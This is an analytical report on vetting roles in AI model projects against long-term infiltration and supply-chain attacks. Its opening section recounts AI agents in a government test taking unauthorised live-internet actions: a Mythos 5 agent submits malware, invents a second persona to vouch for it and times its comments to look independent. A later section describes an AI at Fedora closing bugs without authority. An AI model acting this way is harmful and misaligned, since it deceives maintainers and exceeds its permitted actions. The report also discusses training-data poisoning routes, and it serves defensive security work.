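Parts of the hypothetical $200 persona already exist. The clearest evidence comes from an accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which AI agents tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

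In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that a real programmer's software was connected to the simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the error to the programmer's email domain, which the agent had also found in the test system's records. The agent opened a GitHub account called miraholt31 and proposed a change containing malware to the programmer's network scanner, myNetwork.

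Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the project, posted a warning. The agent altered the code, argued with him, and opened a second account as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the change. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical paper, which includes a plan to delay the second account's comment so that it would seem independent. Demir told Reuters (2026) that he thought he was dealing with a human, and that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked his conclusion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and stood by his warning, and the maintainer refused the change.

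An agent created the Lena Brandt account without human instruction, and the account played the same role as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens had at XZ. The accounts in the incident were at most a few days old and had no honest work behind them, so this was not long-term infiltration. However, some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so a persona can outlast the run that created it.

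AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet. Those caveats concern how often models would do this unprompted, so they matter less to a vetter, because a human attacker could tell a model to do it. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

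Other AI accounts did build up a record in 2026. In February an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, offering help. It claimed that OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, had already accepted at least six of its changes. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes this as "reputation farming" and reports a warning from Lawson's employer, the security firm Socket, that such activity could be preparation for attacks on important software. The agent introduced itself as an AI, which an infiltrator would be very unlikely to do.

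OpenClaw's maintainers found people copying other contributors' proposed changes. The project displayed a badge showing how many of each person's changes it had accepted, and one maintainer says in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) that people copied changes to try to raise that number. The team now gives more weight to screenshots, test results and transcripts of a contributor's conversation with an AI agent. These help show that someone has thought about a change, but so would a patient infiltrator.

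Most people who build up a record of contributions have ordinary reasons. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls accepted contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters look at them, and suspects that many people now use AI to get them with little effort. Demir, who stopped an attack, had gone to GitHub to improve his prospects after more than 20 companies turned him down for internships. A vetter who treated reputation-building as a sign of attack would have suspected him.

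The case that looked most like infiltration from the inside happened at Fedora in May 2026. An AI system working through a contributor's account reassigned dozens of bug reports to that account and closed others without authority. It also submitted an incorrect fix for Fedora's installer and answered objections at such length that a maintainer gave in and accepted it. Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's testing, described this on the project's mailing lists about two weeks after the activity became regular. The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson couldn't tell whether that was true, whether the owner had run the system himself, or whether an attacker was still writing from the owner's address.

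Williamson found nothing outright malicious. According to It's FOSS, the installer team reversed the fix, but two related changes had already gone out in a release. One of the installer's developers wrote that the account had at first looked like "a new eager contributor" and that its replies were odd but plausible. The developer added that an automated attempt at an XZ-style attack might look very similar. The account also had seemingly legitimate activity from January, so its history could not show who or what was using it by May.

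### Whether maintainers can tell

Some experienced people think this worry is exaggerated. Commenters on the Techdirt article argued that maintainers easily spot AI-written patches, and that a chatbot that can't stay consistent from one answer to the next could hardly keep up a con for years. Maintainers do catch many of these patches. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer at matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, recalls that closing an AI agent's proposed change was routine, although the agent then published an attack on his character. His project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. Neil also noticed a contributor whose account had been almost inactive from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier.

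These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because maintainers can only report the accounts they noticed, and some of those accounts said openly that they were AI. Poor quality, the most obvious giveaway, is also becoming less common, which matters because fixing bugs well is a large part of what a patient infiltrator needs to do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, complained in 2025 that worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 he said these had stopped, and that curl was receiving more and more very good reports, nearly all of them written with AI. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation dates the general improvement to spring 2026.

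The cost of a persona depends heavily on how often maintainers expose them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that they expose one automated persona in ten each month. The attacker would have to start about 21 for one to last 29 months, and each survivor would cost about $40,000, roughly a sixth of the cost of a human-run persona that nobody exposes. If maintainers exposed one in five each month, each survivor would cost about $645,000, and hiring a person would be cheaper. Nobody knows the real rate, but a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests that many projects do little to detect such personas. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), about a quarter of maintainers have no check on AI-assisted code, and others trust the contributors they know.

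Detecting AI use also doesn't identify an attacker. If half of honest contributors and nine in ten infiltrators used AI, learning that someone used it would multiply the odds of infiltration by only 1.8. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person, so that people don't gain trust they haven't earned. This would make honest contributors' records more informative, but an infiltrator would keep quiet about the tool, as about one in five contributors in the survey already do.

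Some projects have responded by shutting newcomers out, and GitHub now lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from people they have already added to the project. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that this reduces the volume of bad submissions but does not solve the problem of trust. The malicious releases in both the XZ attack and the more recent Shai-Hulud worm came from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang thinks projects lack reviewers and proper control over what each account can do.

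## Deciding which roles need the most scrutiny

A good record can't rule out a patient infiltrator, so a vetter should start with what each role allows its holder to do. The vetter should list every role that can change the released model, then rank the roles by the most damage their holder could do in one act. The ranking should ignore seniority and length of service, because an infiltrator can acquire both.

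Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) recommends a similar exercise to employers. The steps in its *Role Based Security Risk Assessment* (2020) include identifying critical assets, judging how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, and reviewing existing precautions. Nobody knows how likely infiltration is in a model project, so the ranking below considers only what the holder of each role could do.

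### Ways to change a model

The list of roles is easiest to build by working backwards from the file that users download. It includes the people who can replace that file on the model hub, those who run the system that produces it, and those who supply the code, training text, example answers and ratings that go into it. At each stage the vetter should read the permission settings, since an organisation chart rarely shows who has write access to what.

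Banerjee and Aarne describe two main routes for an attacker, both through training data. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns from a huge body of mostly public text. Outsiders can plant text in that data, as Pliny the Liberator did, but they can't control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. In post-training, the model learns from example answers and people's ratings. Most of this data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access, but an insider can study the filters and write data that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check post-training data less carefully because they expect poisoning to come from the public internet.

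Permission to read the filtering code therefore belongs on the list, even though it doesn't let anyone change the model directly. So does access to the thumbs-up button, if the developer trains on users' ratings, because attackers could gradually shift the model by rewarding bad answers. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. Anyone who can overwrite a checkpoint could do this.

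They write mainly about the largest AI developers. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, though a state may recruit an insider. They worry about executives because senior people can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers handle data and weights directly, and their actions attract less attention. Vetting by job title would miss the engineers and vetting by daily duties would miss the executives, so any power to override a check should be listed separately.

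### Five questions for each role

The vetter considers the worst single thing a person in the role could do and scores each answer from 0 to 2, where 2 is the most dangerous.

1. *Can the holder act alone?* 0 if someone else must always take part, 1 if only large changes need a second person, 2 if nobody else is needed.
2. *Does the act reach a release without another person's review?* 0 if someone examines every change, 1 if someone checks a sample, 2 if nobody looks.
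3. *How many users does it reach?* 0 for under a tenth of downloads, 1 for up to half, 2 for more than half.
4. *Would it leave a visible trace?* 0 if other people can see the change and work out what it does, 1 if they can see only that something changed, 2 if they have no useful record at all.
5. *Can it be reversed?* 0 if the project can restore or rebuild a file, 1 if it must repeat post-training, 2 if it must repeat the whole training run or rely on an outsider to withdraw the file.

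The first two questions are separate because someone can make a change alone and still have a colleague check it before release. The fifth covers only what it would take to publish a clean replacement, since nobody can fully recall a released model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models whose publishers have removed the built-in refusals, found that other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, so deleting one repository leaves the other copies available.

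### A worked example

Suppose a project trains a small model and publishes it on a hub. A second maintainer reads every change to the training code. One curator decides which text to keep, and nobody checks the choices. The build-system owner runs the software that turns the final checkpoint into release files, and nobody compares those files with the checkpoint. Annotation contractors write example answers, and the project checks one in twenty. Three preference raters judge each pair of answers by majority vote, and the project checks a sample of the results. The evaluation author writes the public tests that a model must pass before release.

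The hub account owner uploads the files, and the hub keeps a public history of uploads. A volunteer outside the project then makes compressed copies of those files and keeps no public record of how they were made. These copies account for 60% of all downloads.

| Role | Acts alone | No review | Reach | Little trace | Hard to reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed-copy publisher | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
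| Dataset curator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Build-system owner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Annotation contractor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hub account owner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Preference rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Training-code maintainer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluation author | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The highest score belongs to someone outside the project, whom the project may never have contacted. The 60% is an assumption, but publishers of this kind do reach very large audiences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. An account called lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. These figures cover all kinds of models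 and don't compare downloads of one model's copies with downloads of the original.

The training-code maintainer also scores unexpectedly low, at 4 compared with 7 for an annotation contractor, despite probably being one of the most senior people in the project. The maintainer scores lower because the second maintainer reads every change, whereas nobody reads 95% of the contractor's answers. If the second maintainer approved changes without reading them, the first two scores would each rise from 0 to 2, and the total would rise from 4 to 8. The vetter should find out how reviews actually happen before accepting a low score.

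Adding up scores is crude, and the totals are useful only for ranking roles. They also treat each role separately. The evaluation author can't put anything into the model, but someone who also curated the data could poison it and then delete the test that would have exposed the poisoning. A vetter should score such a combination as a separate role, particularly when one person gradually accumulates jobs, as Jia Tan did in the XZ project.

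### Trusting people or distrusting every change

Some security practitioners would object to ranking people at all. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed meeting held in March 2025 by the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a US research centre. One participant assumed that any commit might be malicious, and others agreed. Another argued that a single commit reveals little about intent, and that a contributor's commits over time reveal more.

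*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 participants from six US government agencies were similarly divided in July. Some favoured trusting nobody by default, and participants mentioned organisations that check the identity of every open-source maintainer. Others preferred partial trust, pointing out that customers of commercial software know which company made it but can't see how it works, while users of open-source software can see the code but often don't know who wrote it. One participant said that in practice nobody reviews open-source code, so somebody has to examine either the contributors or their contributions.

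*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 meeting where ten industry practitioners discussed the risk of depending on one maintainer or reviewer. The practitioners also suggested using odd commit times and sudden changes of signing keys as hints about where to look more closely, though commit times proved a weak clue in the XZ case.

These were small, invited groups, and the reports record opinions without measuring which approach works. But the disagreement matters less when each role is considered separately. Distrusting every change is sensible for training code, where a competent reviewer can usually work out what a change does. It is much less useful for a curated dataset or a compressed model, which nobody can inspect completely, so the project has to rely partly on trusting the contributor. The fourth question helps distinguish these cases.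 If a change leaves a record that reviewers can read, spending on reviewers will probably achieve more than spending on background checks.

The build-system owner falls somewhere in between. People can read build scripts but often don't, and a participant in March called them the place "where everyone has blind spots".

### Three levels of vetting

The totals can be turned into three levels of vetting. Any role that scores 2 on each of the first three questions should move up one level, because its holder can reach most users before anyone can reverse the act. In the example, this moves the build-system owner and the hub account owner to full vetting.

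| Level | Score | What it requires | Rough cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0–4 | Two-factor login, a working contact address, a look at earlier public work | An hour of staff time |
| Standard | 5–7 | Basic checks, plus proof of legal identity, two references from people who have worked with the contributor, and a declaration of employer and funding | $200–$500 and several hours |
| Full | 8–10 | Standard checks, plus confirmed work history, a long interview and a yearly repeat | About $6,000 and weeks or months |

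The dollar figures are rough estimates based on US government background checks. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs these checks, says it charges other agencies $197 for its lightest investigation in the 2027 fiscal year. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, a post on a recruitment site, gives 2026 prices of $455 for a mid-level investigation and $5,890 for the fullest, and DCSA has kept those rates for 2027. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists continuous monitoring at $91.80 a year.

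Delays can be a bigger burden than the fee. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* reports that high-risk cases took 205 days from start to finish in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, against a target of 75. A private project would also get less for its money, because it can't search the records that government investigators can. Many volunteers would refuse full vetting, and a project can't impose it on an outsider who publishes compressed copies.

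### When to remove the power instead

Suppose five people can upload to the project's hub account, but only one regularly does. Full vetting for all five would cost about $29,450 at the government price. Withdrawing upload rights from the other four would take an afternoon and save $23,560. Removing a power is usually cheaper than vetting its holder when the holder rarely uses it, or when an automatic process can do the same job. This isn't an option for the dataset curator, whose job is to choose what goes into the dataset.

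Removing access also protects against stolen credentials, which vetting can't do. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone published malicious versions of existing software packages. The attacker had only a publishing token (a long password used by software) in six of them and the maintainer's account in the other six. Some package registries now offer trusted publishing, in which a registered automatic workflow publishes each release under its own identity, without a maintainer's credentials. But anyone who controls the workflow can then publish, so the project should rescore whoever runs it.

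A project can't stop outsiders from publishing compressed copies of its model, but it can publish its own. If enough users switched to cut the volunteer's share from 60% to under 10%, the number of people exposed would fall by more than five-sixths. The volunteer's score would fall only from 10 to 8, so the vetter should look at the number of users as well as the total score.

### Roles that the list misses

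A vetter who lists only current project members will miss abandoned accounts. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined publishers on Maven Central, a large repository of Java packages, where a publisher can use an internet domain to prove its identity. It identified 4,053 publisher names whose domain had lapsed on a known date, and 547 of them had new releases afterwards. In 214 cases, releases continued after someone had registered the domain again. The original owners may have made many of these releases, and the study doesn't confirm any attack.

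An abandoned email domain creates a similar risk, because whoever buys it may be able to reset the former owner's password. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) reports that Python's package system has required two-factor login for publishers since 2024, and that since 2025 it has checked daily for expired domains and stopped sending password resets to them. More simply, a model project can remove a contributor's permissions on the day they leave and check for unused accounts every few months.

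Automation tokens are easier to overlook because they may have no owner. A developer creates one so that a nightly job can upload checkpoints, then changes jobs, and the token keeps working. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that organisations often create such credentials outside the process that handles staff joining, changing jobs or leaving, and never review them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a security vendor's estimate that machine identities outnumber human ones by 144 to 1. The vendor has an interest in a high estimate, and the ratio doesn't show how many machine identities could alter anything important.

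*Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined GitHub tokens that people had accidentally exposed on the web and found 20 that could publish packages and 20 that could change automated build workflows. One token could access 3,496 repositories, while others could access none. A vetter should score each token by its permissions, as they would a person, and assign it a named owner. The project should delete any token that nobody will own. For the remaining tokens, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends permissions limited to one task and credentials that expire within minutes.

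The hardest roles to vet are those held by volunteers in other projects. If each of the 305 packages behind Hugging Face's Transformers library had two maintainers, standard vetting at $455 each would cost $277,550, and most of the maintainers would have no reason to agree to it. Gao and colleagues also looked for discussions of supply-chain security in 50 popular machine-learning projects and found few. Core frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow discussed it less than the applications built on them. Public discussion is only a rough measure of what a project does about security, but these findings give little reason to assume that the projects have vetted their own maintainers.

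A developer can shorten this list by focusing on packages that run during training or when the release files are made, and by removing those it doesn't need. It can also delay installing new versions. Santos-Grueiro found that a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the 12 attacks. It would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for nearly five weeks. For the few packages that could alter every release and depend on a single volunteer, the developer may do better to pay for a second maintainer than for a background check.

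## Checking a contributor's identity and history

Standard and full vetting both begin with proof of legal identity. That proof can connect an account to a real person, whom a project or a court can later hold responsible, but it doesn't show what the person intends. ByteDance knew who its intern was, and the engineer whom the FBI arrested had worked at OpenAI for more than a year. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders turned against their organisations after joining. Its figures cover only insiders who were caught, so they may understate the number of people who joined with hostile plans.

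Identity checks are still worthwhile because they make some attacks harder. An attacker with 40 automated personas would need 40 convincing sets of identity documents and probably several people to present them. Checks also make a project more likely to recognise an expelled contributor who applies again.

### What each check establishes

The costs below are rough judgements for a small project.

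| Check | What it establishes | Cost | How an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A document exists in that name, and its photo matches whoever shows it | Minutes, plus safe storage of any copy | Forges, borrows or buys one |
| Employer or university confirmation | Someone of that name works or studies there | A phone call or an email | Invents the employer, or uses a real employee's name |
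| Video interview | A live person can answer questions as the contributor | An hour of a colleague's time | Pays a stand-in, or alters the video |
| Meeting in person | A physical person presents themselves as the contributor | Travel, or a wait for the next conference | Sends an intermediary |
| Signed key | Files and messages come from the holder of one particular key | Little, once the contributor has met a signer | Finds careless signers, or steals the key later |
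| Vouching by a member | Someone the project trusts has worked with the contributor | Months of shared work | Does good work for those months |

A contributor signs files with the secret part of a signing key, and anyone can check the signatures with the linked public part. The key by itself proves only that the same holder signed two files. Someone who has checked the contributor's identity can connect the key to that person by signing the public part with their own key.

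### Debian's procedure for new members

Debian's volunteers live all over the world and rarely meet, so the project admits members through a formal five-stage procedure.

1. *Contribution.* Applicants should already be doing useful work. According to Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*, they have usually been uploading packages for six months in the more limited role of Debian Maintainer.
2. *An advocate.* A current member who has worked with the applicant sends a signed email about the applicant's background, past work and plans. Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* asks the advocate to express a belief that the applicant can contribute successfully.
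3. *Identity.* Two members must sign the applicant's key. Debian's *Step 2* requires the applicant to meet them in person and show a passport, driving licence or similar document.
4. *Knowledge and skill.* An application manager questions the applicant about free software and Debian's rules, and looks at examples of their work.
5. *Decision.* The manager writes a report. Debian's Front Desk checks it for formal problems, and the Account Managers decide. They can order further checks or phone the applicant.

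Debian's *Checklist for Application Managers* suggests that an application manager who doubts an applicant's identity ask the applicant's employer or university. If the applicant is a student, the person who confirms their identity should be listed on the university's own staff pages. Other projects could easily copy this precaution, which guards against applicants who supply the phone number of a fake referee.

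Debian says its registration process verifies "identity and intentions", but it checks identity much better than intentions. Questions about free software test whether applicants understand the project's values, and an infiltrator can study for them. Jia Tan would probably have passed every stage except the meeting, since Collin could honestly have written him an excellent recommendation.

The meeting is useful only if people check the documents carefully. In *What defines an identity?* (2014), Debian developer Gunnar Wolf recalls a 2005 conference in Finland where over 200 people lined up to inspect one another's papers. The inspection took about two hours, roughly 36 seconds per person. By the end nobody was checking anything, and everyone trusted someone else to report a problem.

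A year later, in Mexico, the developer Martin Krafft showed people an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a country. Dozens agreed to sign his key. Krafft reported that only one person in ten had refused, but a message in *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (2006) casts doubt on the figure, because Javier Fernández-Sanguino Peña had noted which keys he wouldn't sign and told nobody. The experiment also couldn't show whether a stranger would have succeeded, because many of those present, including Wolf, already knew Krafft well. Debian later changed its key-signing format so that people spend longer talking and don't have to sign everyone's key.

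Krafft and another developer, Steve Langasek, were still arguing about the episode in 2009. Krafft thought signatures should ensure that an upload or a vote comes from the same person who passed Debian's admission process. He didn't expect them to stop spies. Langasek replied, in *GPG keysigning?* (2009), that Debian did little review of its maintainers' work and that one malicious package could cause millions or billions of dollars in damage, so he wanted a physical person whom the authorities could prosecute. He conceded that a government document isn't necessarily a high bar, but said that forging one is usually a crime, which gives the state a reason to help find the forger.

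Krafft's aim is relevant to impersonation and stolen accounts, while Langasek's is more relevant to long-term infiltration. However, the threat of prosecution deters only people the police might reach.

### False identities in hiring

North Korea earns money by placing skilled programmers in remote jobs abroad under false identities. Most of these workers seem more interested in a salary than in sabotage, so they are a poor guide to how common infiltration is, but they are a hard test for identity checks. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint government warning on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), also links them to the theft of data and cryptocurrency.

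The alert describes both forged documents and images of documents provided by people in other countries. The code-hosting company GitLab found an operation that had created at least 135 personas. These personas gained access to at least 48 private codebases. According to Biometric Update's account of the research, the operators used fake passports to verify accounts on email and professional networking sites, and just over 40% of their attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance, someone who tried three times would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. Websites ran these checks, and an employer who compared each passport with a face on a video call might catch more fakes.

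Interviews have failed too. In October 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against 14 people for helping North Korean workers get jobs, in a scheme that affected more than 70 American companies. VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* reports that the indictment alleges conspirators abroad told a helper in Ohio to hire an actor for an in-person job interview. Another supposed employee avoided using a camera by submitting a form purportedly signed by a psychologist. These allegations are unproven, but the FBI separately warned that North Korean workers pay Americans in financial difficulty to sit for video interviews and give fingerprints and urine samples.

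Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, adds that some workers now pass their jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria. For a single employee, a company could therefore check one person's documents, interview an actor, fingerprint a third person and receive code from a freelancer, so each check might return a correct result about a different person.

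An employer can check that the same person appears on every call. A colleague could call at short notice, compare the contributor's face with earlier calls and the identity document, and ask them to explain a change they had just submitted. An actor would struggle to explain the change, though someone could feed them answers.

Location checks have a similar weakness, because helpers keep company laptops in their American homes while the workers operate them from abroad. In September 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices.

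More expensive vetting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that even a US federal agency had hired one of these workers. Greig cites an FBI warning that these workers are now seeking identities suitable for jobs with security clearances. If someone borrows the name of a person with a clean record, a $6,000 background check may only confirm that the record is clean. All these cases became known because the checks had failed, and there is no matching count of impostors whom the same checks turned away, so the cases show that each check can fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

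The theft of more than $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency platform, in April 2026 looked more like long-term infiltration. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* describes how Drift's own investigation traced the operation to a conference about six months earlier, where people from a supposed trading firm had approached its staff. They held months of ordinary business discussions, met Drift's contributors again in several countries and put $1 million of their own money into the platform. Their profiles included employment histories, public credentials and professional contacts.

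Investigators linked the operation to North Korea, but Drift said the people who came to the meetings weren't North Korean. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX told The Record that contacts close to the findings thought two of the three intermediaries hadn't realised what they were involved in. An unwitting intermediary is particularly hard to catch, because their passport and career may be genuine and they can sincerely deny bad intentions. Drift dealt with its attackers as business partners rather than code contributors, but a maintainer who meets a friendly programmer at a conference has much the same evidence to judge them by.

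These cases also weaken Langasek's argument about accountability. Police arrested two of the 14 defendants in the October case, both Americans. The others, many from a Chinese city on the North Korean border, remain at large. Identity checks may make it harder to recruit local helpers, who risk prison, but do little to deter the organisers.

### Pseudonyms

Some honest contributors hide their legal names because they fear harassment, their employer or their government. Wolf knows many people who live under pseudonyms, and he would sign their keys under those names. He relies on knowing the person and doesn't trust government documents. A strict real-name rule would exclude some honest contributors, and an attacker with a borrowed passport could still get in.

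The main argument against pseudonyms is that people can create new identities with almost no effort, which is also the premise of Friedman and Resnick's model. Some participants at the US government meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe warned that, without safeguards such as identity checks, adversaries could easily run several personas. Others replied that open-source contributors have reputations even when nobody knows who they are. However, a patient infiltrator can build a reputation too.

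A contributor can use a pseudonym in public without being anonymous to everyone. Debian Wiki's *Identification of the Applicant*, last updated in 2020, accepts pseudonyms in certain circumstances but says it should be possible to link the applicant's key to a real-world identity. An AI model project could ask one or two trusted people to check a contributor's identity documents and tell the rest of the project only that the check had taken place. They shouldn't keep copies, because a leak would expose the people with the strongest reasons to hide. This check seems a reasonable minimum for someone who can publish a release alone, but it is unnecessary for someone whose code changes other people read in full.

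### Nationality

Some people would also treat certain nationalities as a warning sign. Participants in the meeting Hamer and colleagues describe thought foreign influence in open source was growing, and some considered the countries associated with a project's maintainers a risk factor. The best argument for considering nationality is that a government can pressure even honest people if they or their families live under its control.

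Langasek suggested that if Debian had little trust in an applicant's government, it should ask for more evidence of other kinds, such as sustained and significant contributions. This is fairer than a ban, but a patient infiltrator can supply that evidence too.

Matsuoka takes the opposite view. He starts his analysis by treating national origin, jurisdiction and branding as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk. Since anyone in the supply chain could introduce a backdoor, he wants people to assess each model file by its history and behaviour. The argument is convincing for models that have passed through many hands. It is less complete for people, because an infiltrator behaves well until the attack and the argument doesn't address contributors who are compelled to act.

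Nationality is a poor way to screen contributors, since attackers can choose which nationality to claim. The false identities in GitLab's research were of people from Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia. Greig reports that North Korean recruiters often claim to be Chinese, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Nobody has established where Jia Tan lived, and the attacker presumably chose the name.

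Suppose a hostile state has five infiltrators in a community that also includes 1,000 of that state's honest citizens. If only one of the five admits to that nationality, a ban on it removes 1,000 honest people and one infiltrator, and leaves the other four.

The best-known exclusion of this kind had a legal basis. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people, most of them with Russian email addresses, from the maintainers list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He cited compliance requirements without explaining them, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, later explained that the requirements applied to people whose employers were under US sanctions.

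Supporters argued that a project with so many ties to the United States had to obey US sanctions. Critics objected to the lack of warning and to a vague initial explanation that left other contributors unsure whether the rule applied to them. Nobody had publicly accused the maintainers of planting malicious code, and the change left their existing code in the kernel. The case therefore shows that a project may have to consider nationality or employment for legal reasons, but it is not evidence that doing so finds infiltrators.

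Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, recommends that employers screen everyone in similar roles the same way and record objective signs, such as inconsistent identity data or unexplained changes of location. An AI model project could likewise ask every candidate for a sensitive role who employs and funds them, and whether anyone could force them to act against the project. Some will lie, but the questions also cover people from friendly countries whose employers might pressure them.

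### Searching contribution records

Few projects have the resources to check everyone's identity, so software that picked out the accounts most in need of a check would help. Ruby Nealon, a security engineer at GitLab, tried this for *Beneath the Mask*, using XZ Utils and 19 comparison projects. She chose projects that systemd depends on, directly or indirectly, or that are needed to build it. One had 14 contributors and another 307.

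Nealon put the projects' public records into a graph database, which stores people, email addresses and code changes as points and the relationships between them as links. This made it fairly simple to search for contributors with a combination of traits, such as having joined recently and having accepted their own changes.

Nealon's first query looked for unreviewed self-merges. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change through a pull request, and somebody with permission merges it into the project. In a self-merge, the same person does both. Of the 1,996 people who had written a pull request, 40 had merged at least one of their own without anyone else reviewing it. Nealon kept the 19 who had first done so less than 24 months after their first commit. She then removed anyone whose first commit was over four years old, which left seven, and anyone whose first self-merge didn't come after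 their first commit, which left four.

The second query looked for people who had written a large share of a project's commits during a small part of its history. Tan's GitHub account, JiaT75, wrote 17.4% of the commits in XZ over 12.5% of the project's history. Nealon set looser limits, more than 5% of commits and less than 20% of the history, to catch an attacker earlier. Six people met these limits, and four remained after she again removed those whose first commit was over four years old.

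| Account | Time to first unreviewed self-merge | Unreviewed self-merges | Share of commits | Share of history | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiaT75 | 10 months | 24 | 17.4% | 12.5% | The XZ infiltrator |
| Contributor A | 2 months | 43 | 6.9% | 4.7% | New principal maintainer |
| Contributor B | 7 months | 7 | – | – | Long-term contributor whose old email had no link to the current account |
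| Contributor C | 20 months | 3 | – | – | Same company email domain as the maintainer |
| Contributor D | – | – | 7.2% | 16.7% | Maintainer with a company address |
| Contributor E | – | – | 18.4% | 18.3% | Long-term contributor and maintainer |

A dash means the account wasn't on that query's final list. Contributor A, whom nobody has accused of anything, looked more suspicious than Tan on several measures. A began merging alone sooner and did it more often. A's share of the commits was also 1.48 times A's share of the history, compared with 1.39 times for Tan.

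Nealon considers both queries viable because they produced short lists that included Tan. However, she designed the queries and set their limits based on his known behaviour, so finding him was not an independent test. Because he was the only infiltrator on either list, the study can't show how many others the queries would catch. The queries also depend on code-hosting records, so they can't assess an annotator or rater who never submits code.

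### How many flags would be false

One flag in four was correct in this sample, but the sample deliberately included a known infiltrator. The first query produced three false alarms among the other 1,995 people, a rate of about 0.15%. If someone ran it on a million contributors, ten of whom were infiltrators, the expected results would be:

*false alarms = 999,990 × 3 ÷ 1,995 ≈ 1,500*

*share of flags that are correct = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,500) ≈ 0.7%*

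This assumes the query catches all ten infiltrators. If it caught five, about 0.3% of the flags would be correct. At two hours per flag, checking them all would take about 3,000 hours, nearly two years of one person's working time.

Three false alarms are too few to give a precise rate. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.03% to 0.44%, or roughly 310 to 4,400 false alarms per million people. A vetter could check only the people both queries flagged, who in Nealon's data were Tan and Contributor A. But one false alarm among 1,995 people would still mean about 500 per million, so about 2% of the flags would be correct even if both queries caught every infiltrator.

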